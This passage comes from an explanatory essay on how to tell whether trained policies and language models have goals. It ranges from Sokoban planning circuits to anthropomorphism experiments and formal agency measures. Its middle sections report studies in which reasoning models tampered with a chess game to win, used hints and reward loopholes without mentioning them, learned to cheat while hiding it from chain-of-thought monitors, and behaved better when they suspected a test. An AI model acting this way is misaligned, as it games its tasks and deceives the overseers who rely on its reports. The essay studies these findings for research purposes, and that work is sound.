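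1. It marks the first few squares of a path next to each box and each target.
2. It lengthens these paths a little on every pass, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 channels that did not hold paths lowered it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers made the connections that lengthen paths 1.4 times as strong.

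The researchers describe the network as a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained system that has learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. They also think what it learned to value differs slightly from its reward. The reward penalised every step, but the strength of a path in the network does not depend on the path's length. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

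A sceptic can fairly say that spreading activity across a grid is a simple mechanism, and that the network's layout, with a set of activations for each square, suits Sokoban unusually well. Bush and colleagues did find signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in games of every kind. None of these studies decoded a tunnel from a Breakout policy. Still, the Sokoban network has states that represent where the boxes will go, and changing those states changes where it pushes them. That comes close to what List requires of an intention, whether or not the network's play surprises anyone. It also shows that we can't tell from the training method alone whether a policy plans.

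### Reasoning in words

Researchers have used similar methods to find plans in language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, possible rhyme words were active inside the model before it started the second line. When they suppressed one of these words, the model ended the line differently. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication in open models. It also reports that a family of editing methods that worked for recalling facts failed for planning, so an edit that has no effect is weak evidence that there is no plan.

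Recent language models seem easier to examine for evidence of goals, because they write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning may include a statement of what the model is trying to do, whereas the Atari policy that learned to tunnel through the bricks in Breakout produces no explanation of its behaviour.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, often tampered with the game instead of playing normally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. In one case, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

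That sentence is better evidence of an intention than anything in the CoastRunners video. It names an outcome, separates that outcome from the usual way of reaching it, and comes before the action it would explain. But the researchers set the goal of winning, so the model contributed only the method. The sentence also suggests a test. If the model tampers because it expects to lose, it should play normally against an engine weak enough to beat.

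Written reasoning could also help to distinguish motives that lead to the same action. Suppose a model broke into the computer that scores its test. It might be looking for the answers or trying to find out how the scoring works. An investigator would have to rely on what the model wrote and what it did with its access to tell which. The written reasoning would be useful only if it reflected the model's actual motive.

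### Does the written reasoning match the real one?

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a loophole earned reward. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time but, in most of the settings, mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

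Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a different mismatch in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments cannot have determined the answer. Some smaller models did this often (13% for GPT-4o mini), while the best reasoning models rarely did (0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length).

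Other results are more favourable to written reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that cheated on programming tasks. They found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that saw only their actions. But when they trained a model to avoid reasoning that looked bad, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the hint experiments are too easy, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. They found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks so hard that they had to reason in writing.

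When a model writes that it will tamper with a game and then follows the steps it described, the text probably helped produce the action. We learn much less when a model writes nothing of the kind, since the models in Chen's study used hints and loopholes without mentioning them. Long, detailed reasoning about a hard task deserves more trust than a short explanation of an easy choice, and any reasoning deserves less trust if developers have trained it to look acceptable.

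### Lessons from ape language

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think researchers have been too quick to find intentions in such material. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal its developers did not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In a well-known story from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing about the water and then about the bird. Nobody can tell which from a single story, and enthusiastic trainers tended to choose the more exciting interpretation.

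Summerfield and his colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. They object to its reliance on anecdotes, studies without proper control conditions, and the lack of a clear theory of what scheming is. They also object to mentalistic wording, such as saying that a model "pretends" or "wants", where the evidence supports only a description of its outputs. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or unimportant. Much of their criticism applies equally to research on game-playing policies. "To feign success" in NetHack and "purposely wants to build a tunnel" in Breakout are the kind of wording they object to.

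Some of the research can meet these objections. The chess study gave several models the same task and compared how they behaved with and without a nudge, so it did not rest on one striking transcript. Mentalistic wording can also be useful if it leads to predictions that could fail. Unlike "it produced a sequence of commands", "it wants to win and doesn't care how" leads to such a prediction, that the model will tamper with other games it is losing. Describing the mouse as going for cheese was useful in the same way, because the researchers used that description to choose a new destination and the mouse often went there.

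Researchers can run a similar experiment on written reasoning by changing it and seeing whether the action changes too. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated covert rule-breaking by reasoning models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The models often wrote that their situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that such reasoning made covert behaviour less likely, and that its absence made covert behaviour more likely. So at least some of what the models wrote affected what they did, and a model's good behaviour in a test may depend partly on recognising the test.

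## Experiments on people who watch unpredictable machines

Washoe's trainers tended to choose the more exciting interpretation of her signs, and people who watch game-playing policies may do the same. Psychologists have tested one way this could happen by varying how predictable a machine seems and measuring how much of a mind people attribute to it. If people attribute more of a mind to a machine just because it seems unpredictable, they will tend to report agency after a surprise whether or not the machine has any.

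### Alarm clocks and random answers

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues ran six studies of anthropomorphism, which they define as attributing humanlike mental states to nonhuman things. The first was a survey of students. The more often their computers malfunctioned, the more the students said the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or its own beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). But people with faulty computers may also be angrier at them, or know less about them, so the other five studies were experiments.

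In the second study, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner can program Clocky to run away or to jump on them when they press snooze. Others read only that it does one or the other. Everyone read descriptions that presented half the gadgets as predictable and the rest as unpredictable. They then rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take these questions literally.

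The table gives average ratings from this experiment and the three that followed. A rating of 1 means "not at all".

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Mind rating: less predictable, or more reason to predict | Mind rating: comparison | Top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 people | Whether a gadget's owner controls what it does | 2.02 | 1.69 | 7 |
| 23 people in a brain scanner | The same | 2.73 | 1.58 | 5 |
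| 55 museum visitors | Whether a robot says yes half the time or mostly repeats one answer | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 5 |
| 63 people | Whether people predict a robot's actions for money | 2.20 | 1.65 | 7 |

The ratings moved in the same direction every time, but every average stayed below the midpoint of its scale. In the scanner experiment, four of the 23 people gave every gadget the lowest possible rating. Unpredictability made people less sure that a gadget had no mind, but did not convince them that it had one.

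The museum experiment comes closest to testing surprise on its own. Visitors asked a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions about anything they liked, and a computer picked the answers at random. In one version, the robot said yes half the time, so each answer had a surprisal of 1 bit for anyone who knew the proportions. In the others, it gave one answer 80% of the time, and the average surprisal was about 0.72 bits. None of the answers depended on the questions, so visitors had no goal to discover, yet they attributed more mind to the most random version. The effect was modest. When Waytz and colleagues compared the versions in pairs, only the difference between the most random robot and the one that mostly said no was statistically significant.

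One problem is that "a mind of its own" is also an idiom for something that won't do what its owner wants, so a gadget outside its owner's control fits it by definition. The only question in the scanner experiment used this phrase, which may be why that experiment found the largest difference. Waytz and colleagues reply that the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a brain region that people use to think about other minds. That region also responds to rewards and prediction errors, so they checked which other regions were active along with it and found a network that previous research had linked to thinking about minds. This makes it less likely that participants were merely using a figure of speech, though it is evidence only about how people think of gadgets.

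### Why uncertainty might lead people to see minds

To explain this, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) argue in *On seeing human* that how much people anthropomorphise depends on how readily a thing brings human traits to mind, how much they want company, and how much they want to understand and predict what is around them, which psychologists call effectance motivation. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a driver who has nothing to work out when a car starts, but gives it a mind and gets angry at it when it doesn't.

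People know a lot about human beings, so they can easily explain events in terms of human motives. The psychologist Fritz Heider noticed this in his work with an animated film of moving shapes. The film was chaotic when described as movements, but viewers saw a pattern in the events once they gave the shapes motives.

Two of the experiments by Waytz and colleagues tested this explanation directly. In one, 63 people watched the same six clips of a household robot, each of which stopped before the robot finished what it was doing. Half the participants had to predict how each clip would end and earned a dollar for every correct answer. They attributed more mind to the robot than the others did. Because both groups saw the same behaviour, the difference must have come from the observers' situation. It is less clear that the effect was specific to minds, because the paid group also rated the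 robot somewhat higher on traits such as efficiency, and the analysis did not show that the increase was reliably larger for mental traits.

The identical clips also help address a rival explanation, that an unpredictable gadget reminds people of humans because they think of humans as unpredictable. A separate survey of 39 people gave that explanation little support, since 24 said predictable movement was more typical of humans.

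The last study reversed the procedure. Forty-two people watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. The researchers told them to think of two of these as having human qualities and to describe the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived rather than actual success at understanding and prediction.

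That gap matters for the argument from surprise to agency. Attributing a goal to a policy is supposed to make it predictable again, and a person who has just attributed one may feel that it has. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* points out that people who attribute goals to a thing also assume it is rational, predictable and consistent, so the feeling of understanding may partly come from that assumption. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* suggests that the influence may run both ways, because uncertainty may lead people to anthropomorphise, which may then make things seem less uncertain. Only testing people's predictions can show whether an attribution is useful or just comforting. The researchers who steered the maze mouse with imaginary cheese ran such a test. People who treated the war-game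 policy as if it were a human commander often predicted its attacks wrongly.

### Robots that move, and robots that people expect to meet

Later work with robots has given the idea mixed support. Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, found that people anthropomorphised a robot more and accepted it more readily when they expected to interact with it and its behaviour was unpredictable. This fits the theory well, because someone who is about to deal with a machine has a reason to predict what it will do.

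Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, found no such effect. They recruited 54 people to move their heads in step with a robot in one session and out of step with it in another. A robot that doesn't follow a person's movements should seem more human if unpredictability suggests a mind, whereas one that copies them should if similarity does. Neither participants' questionnaire answers nor the amount of money they chose to share with the robot differed between the sessions. The study was designed to detect a moderate effect, so it could have missed a small one, and Heijnen and colleagues accept that their design may have been at fault. Moving out of step is also a rather mild kind of unpredictability.

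*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found, according to its full title, that how researchers introduced a robot and how it behaved influenced mind perception in virtual but not real-world environments. Most of the experiments by Waytz and colleagues used descriptions, videos or a robot on a screen, which limits what they show about a robot in the same room. But people usually watch Atari policies on a screen too.

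The way researchers introduce a machine may raise people's ratings of it before it does anything. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that people expected more humanlike explanations from robots that looked more human, but expected quite humanlike explanations from every robot in the study. One suggested reason is that the researchers had introduced the robots as working autonomously in a home and explaining themselves, which seems to require something like thinking and wanting. Calling a policy an "agent" before showing a video of it could have a similar effect.

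### A robot that cheats

In 2010 Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale tested behaviour that served a purpose, unlike the behaviour in the experiments with gadgets and Asimo. People played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that either played fairly or cheated in one of two ways. It sometimes announced that it had won when it had lost, or it changed its hand gesture to a winning one after seeing the other player's. According to *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, lecture slides by Hart, who helped to run the experiment, the game lasted 20 rounds, with false announcements in three of them.

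In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) report that people spoke more to the cheating robots, and treat this as a sign that people saw more agency in them. Changing the gesture had a stronger effect than announcing a false result. Short and colleagues concluded that cheating implied a mental state, the desire to win. A false announcement could easily be a fault in the robot's vision, but a hand that changes from scissors to rock at just the right moment is harder to explain that way.

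Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues (2015) separated surprise from the robot's goal more carefully. Their robot always cheated by changing its gesture, but different versions did so to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. Cheating to lose breaks the rules just as plainly as cheating to win, and is arguably stranger. Yet people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version, which unexpectedness alone cannot explain.

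Cheating to win also makes the other player lose the round, so a purpose is not the only possible explanation. People more readily attribute bad events than good ones to an outside agent, and Litoiu and colleagues thought that humans might have evolved a special sensitivity to cheats. Yasuda and colleagues therefore tested whether other kinds of bad behaviour had the same effect. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. After its first two losses in the middle ten rounds, the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player, or paused to stretch its hand.

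All three kinds of bad behaviour provoked stronger emotional reactions than the stretching did. But in written descriptions after the game, people attributed significantly more agency, and more beliefs, intentions and desires, only to the cheating robot than to the stretching one. People spoke an average of 35% of all their words during the two rounds in which the robot cheated, compared with 15% for the insults, 10% for the swearing and 7% for the stretching. The difference between cheating and the other two bad behaviours in the written descriptions was not statistically significant, so the results do not show that cheating has a unique effect.

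The measure also set a low bar for treating the robot as an agent. Two coders read each description without knowing which robot the person had played. One of their examples of treating the robot as an agent was "The robot is cute and full of tricks", which a person could write about a toy. A human operator was running the robot from another room, so any intention behind the cheating belonged to the researchers.

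In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people played a repeated game for money against a human, a robot or a computer. Those who afterwards rated the robot higher for its capacity to plan and act were less inclined to say that it had caused an unexpectedly small payment. The researchers found no such relationship for the computer. These results are correlational, but they don't fit the simple view that an unpleasant surprise makes people see a machine as an agent and hold it responsible.

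### Cues that work on infants

The many stories adults have heard about robots with minds may affect how they answer. Infants have not heard these stories, and researchers can find out what they expect by measuring how long they look at something, since infants usually look longer at events that surprise them.

Movement that seems to start by itself is one cue to agency. In 2005, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself towards one of two objects. After the objects changed places, the infants looked longer when the box went to the other object, as if they had expected it to keep the same goal.

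György Gergely and colleagues tested a more demanding cue in 1995. One-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Infants showed no such preference if the barrier had never been in the way and the jumps had served no purpose. The infants who had seen the circle clear the barrier seem to have expected it to take the shortest available route to its goal, and to have been surprised when it didn't.

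Gergely Csibra (2008) then studied variation in behaviour. Earlier research had suggested that infants of six and a half months would attribute a goal to a person or a humanoid robot but not to a moving box. Csibra showed infants of that age a box that slightly varied its route to a target, always taking an efficient one, and they did attribute a goal to it. He concluded that variable behaviour is the most important cue. However, the box always ended up in the same place.

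Asimo's random yeses and noes also varied, but without leading to a consistent result. An experiment that manipulates "unpredictability" can easily confuse this cue with variation that keeps leading to the same result. Random variation makes adults slightly more willing to attribute a mind to a machine. When something keeps reaching the same result in different ways, even infants have grounds to predict that it will do so again by whatever route is open.

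### Would designers make the same mistake?

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, museum visitors and other members of the public, and none had built the machine. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares what AI researchers and the public believe about experience in AI, but it does not examine how a surprising move affects a researcher's judgement.

Designers are probably less susceptible. *Seeing Minds in Others* describes evidence that people fall back on intentional explanations of machines when they are uncertain and have no better explanation, for instance because they know little about computers. Waytz and colleagues likewise say that people who want to understand something can explain it in other ways if a more suitable concept is available. Designers have several such concepts, such as a software bug or a badly chosen reward. Knowing about a mechanism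 can also change people's less deliberate responses. Heijnen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did a reaction-time task alongside a robot. The robot's presence affected their responses less when they believed it was "purely deterministic" than when they believed it was autonomous and inspired by biology.

On the other hand, designers want to predict their policies' behaviour much more than a participant who could win six dollars does, and they expect to keep working with those policies. Knowing how a policy was trained also doesn't readily explain a particular move. Even researchers who knew how a Breakout policy was trained wrote that it wanted to build its tunnel, though the phrase may be shorthand and cannot show how often designers mistakenly attribute wants to a policy.

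Researchers could test whether hearing that a policy surprised its builders makes people expect it to pursue goals. They would show experienced designers the same clips of the policy playing a game, telling half of them that its builders had predicted the play and the other half that the play had astonished the builders. Everyone would then bet on what the policy would do after a change to the game. If the second group bet more heavily on goal-directed play, the difference would be due to what they had been told, because the policy and clips would be the same. Researchers could also check the bets against the policy's later play to see which group was right, which they could not do with answers to a questionnaire about minds.

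### What a bias in observers implies

If surprise does make people more willing to report agency, their reports are weaker evidence of it, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose, using invented figures, that observers of unsurprising machines report agency in 60% of the machines that have it and 20% of those that don't. A report of agency then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 50% probability of agency to 75%. If surprise increases these figures to 80% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the same report raises the probability only to 57%.

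The report is now weak evidence for agency. It would be evidence against agency only if observers reported agency more often in machines that lack it than in machines that have it, and none of these experiments suggests that they do. Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. For example, *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) notes that people who want control and predictability also attribute more thoughts and intentions to other human beings, who do have them.

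Predictability may also bias observers against seeing agency. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people whose behaviour is rote and predictable can seem like mindless automatons. If so, observers could overlook agency in a policy that pursued its goal exactly as its designers expected.

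## Formal tests of agency

Infants who have watched a box move repeatedly to the same target expect it to go there again. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a deliberate way of making such predictions, which he calls the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do what is rational given its beliefs and desires. He contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics and a thing's physical make-up, and the design stance, in which we predict from what its makers designed it to do. In his view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

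*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it keeps the room near the chosen temperature" and "it turns the heating on below that temperature" are about equally simple. The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for a game-playing computer. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" describes it in one short sentence, while a mechanical description would have to list a huge number of weights.

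Several research groups have replaced these informal comparisons with calculations and experiments. They disagree about what an explanation in terms of goals must outperform, so surprise plays a different role in each test.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for a sequence of actions. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

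P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent explanation gave to the observed actions, and D is the probability that the device explanation gave to them. Each is an average over many possibilities. A averages over every goal on a list, and D averages over every rule on another list.

Behaviour is evidence of agency when a goal makes it less surprising than a mechanical rule does. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent explanation gives each observed action a probability of 0.9 and the device explanation gives it 0.5. Ten actions then favour the agent explanation by (0.9 / 0.5)^10 = 1.8^10, or about 357 to 1. Their total surprisal is 1.5 bits under the agent explanation and 10 bits under the device explanation. The designers' predictions are not part of this calculation, so the ratio would be the same even if they had given each action a probability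 of 0.01.

Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device moved according to a rule based only on its last move and what was in the square ahead, which still allowed more than 10^14 different rules. The table gives the study's results, converted into bits and odds.

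| What the triangle did | Surprisal if an agent | Surprisal if a device | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 54 bits | 26 bits | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 66 bits | 29 bits | Over 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 16 bits | 26 bits | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 104 bits | 121 bits | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
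| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 44 bits | 93 bits | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 208 bits | 204 bits | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The random path was the most surprising under either explanation. Guessing evenly among the four moves would have given a surprisal of 200 bits, so both explanations predicted the path slightly worse than guessing. The calculated probability that the path came from an agent was only 8%, though it should have been the highest of all the paths if surprise alone indicated agency.

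An agent can pass the test without being efficient. The clumsy route to the blue balloon gave higher odds of agency than the direct route to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so few simple rules would have led there, and the longer path also provided more evidence.

The result for the path that changed direction depends heavily on the list of goals. The 44-bit figure assumes that an agent can switch goals partway. When agents had to keep one goal throughout, the surprisal under the agent explanation rose to 133 bits, and the device explanation fit much better. Similarly, an observer might say that the triangle following the walls "wants to avoid walls", but that goal was not on the list, so the result shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon.

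The devices were also rather limited. A network that plays Atari games receives the whole screen and can react to objects far from its character, so a fair comparison would need a longer list of rules. Orseau and colleagues consider a list of every rule that a computer could follow, giving more weight to shorter programs. But some of those programs contain a goal and a method for pursuing it, so they behave exactly like agents. The device explanation then needs only enough extra length to describe the method, so the agent explanation's advantage can't exceed that fixed amount, however long we watch.

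They suggest reducing this problem by also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This can penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they propose a larger penalty on complicated goals to compensate. No setting of these penalties is neutral, and a borderline system could count as an agent under some settings and a device under others.

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance, which is important for trained policies. As in the boat race, an observer who knows that training strengthens whatever earns reward can predict a policy's behaviour about as well as one who attributes a goal to it.

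### The causal definition

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that we cannot recognise an agent just from what it does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, so if we looked only at its actual behaviour, we might credit it with a goal. They also point out that comparing the lengths of explanations doesn't work in very simple settings. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it.

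Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

In a small example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If somebody changes the game so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, choosing right finds it only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to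 the left once repeated trials have shown it the change. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that always runs right won't switch in either case, although the two mice behave identically in the original game.

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that can also separate ends from means:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it finds cheese. Identify the rule that determines each one.
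2. Change one rule while holding the others fixed. For example, make the floor more slippery. Once the mouse has had time to learn, check whether it chooses differently.
3. Break the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to find cheese anywhere. If it no longer adjusts to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means.
4. Break the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If its choices still change when the cheese moves, they are not changing for the sake of the cheese.

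This procedure provably identifies the agents and their goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change and never changes its policy without a reason. Real learning systems do not fully meet these assumptions, so a slow learner could fail the test only because it had not yet adapted to a change.

On this definition, designers' surprise is relevant only if it leads them to predict how the system would behave in a changed world. Even a dull move is good evidence of agency if the system drops it as soon as it stops working, while a brilliant, unforeseen move is no evidence if the system would have made it regardless of the result.

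The definition has an awkward consequence for game-playing policies, which Kenton and colleagues say will not in general be agents once training has ended, because their rules for choosing actions no longer change. A policy and its training process together do count as an agent, because training in a different game would have produced a different policy. They treat thermostats the same way, since an installed thermostat would carry on as before if the heater started to cool the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Butlin also traces agency to training, but he attributes it to the finished policy.

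*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a doctor who adjusts treatments as diseases become more or less common. An observer who can't see the diseases can work out how they cause each other by changing the diseases and seeing how the treatments change. In simulations, this method recovered the causal structure accurately even when the doctor's choices were far from optimal. So a system that adapts successfully to many changes must in some sense contain information about causes. This kind of evidence is missing for an Atari policy whose score collapses when its opponent stops moving.

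### Goal-directedness by degrees

The causal definition divides systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

A goal does not predict behaviour until we also say how skilled the system is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a policy could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its skill. They then pick the level that best predicts what the system does:

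MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the policy under study, π* is one of the model policies, and n is the number of available actions. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over outcomes when following π. For a single decision, each model policy chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility measures success at the goal. Choices are random when β is zero and serve the goal more reliably as β increases.

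Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Converted to bits, these scores mean that assuming the mouse wants cheese reduces surprisal per choice by 0.28 bits for the first mouse and 1 bit for the second.

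A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They note that anyone who prefers a negative score for the fleeing mouse can add a minus sign. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal its actions can't affect, such as an outcome that would happen anyway.

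The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The policy starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points for reaching the top right. It loses 10 points on the cliff squares between those corners and 1 point on every other square. There is a 30% chance that wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move. As the researchers made more of the best policy's moves random, its MEG fell towards zero.

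A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The best policy's MEG for the official goal fell, because many other policies would also have done well. But the score stayed high when a neural network was used to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its moves better than the official goal did. Success is stronger evidence of a system's goal when few other ways of acting would have produced it.

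MEG compares a goal's predictions only with those of random choice. A policy made of trained reactions could choose the same actions as a policy that plans, and would then get the same score. A high MEG score in Pong therefore rules out random play, but not a "device" in Orseau and colleagues' sense.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If these include the system's own actions, any policy that never acts randomly can get the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the "goal" of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out what the system actually pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating the score as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables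 provide.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that if a system's actions can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate states, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) towards those states will be at least as high as towards the outcome. A Pong player's moves, for example, affect the score only through the positions of the paddles and ball. MEG alone therefore can't distinguish a player that wants points from one that only wants the paddles and ball in certain places.

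### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

All these tests require an observer to choose something first, such as a list of goals or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition on which a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and claim that each depends on a separate choice:

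1. **It is an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the world. For a game-playing program, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers.
2. **It is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. To identify the source, we need to decide which causes to include in our account, and two reasonable selections can give different answers.
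3. **It has a goal.** We can describe any behaviour as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees "wants" 20 degrees, and a rock might "want" to convince everyone that it's a rock. We need a principle to exclude goals like these, and there are several to choose from.
4. **It adapts its behaviour to its inputs.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different screens, which looks adaptive. But it always gives the same output for the same screen, so in another sense it never changes.

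A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on all these choices together, which they call a reference frame. They leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of reference frames to future work.

The argument shows that observers have to make these choices. The description of the choices as "arbitrary" is less convincing, because some frames suit a given purpose better than others. Supposing that the rock wants to convince people it's a rock doesn't help predict where it will roll. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers could select frames by their predictive power, which is close to Dennett's view.

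A measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but once the frame is specified, a measurement of the speed is either right or wrong. Likewise, two observers who agree on a policy's boundary, its possible goals and the rival explanations should get the same result from the same data.

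Frame-dependence also differs from the view that a thing has agency only while we can't predict it. An observer who learns more about a policy can keep the same boundary and candidate goals, and so reach the same answer about whether it is an agent. Moving the boundary does change the answer. Kenton's and Butlin's accounts of a finished policy differ partly because Kenton and his colleagues include the training process within the boundary.

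### A causal definition of intention

A system can have a goal without intending everything it brings about. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking whether an agent would still act the same way if an outcome were certain anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money without it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

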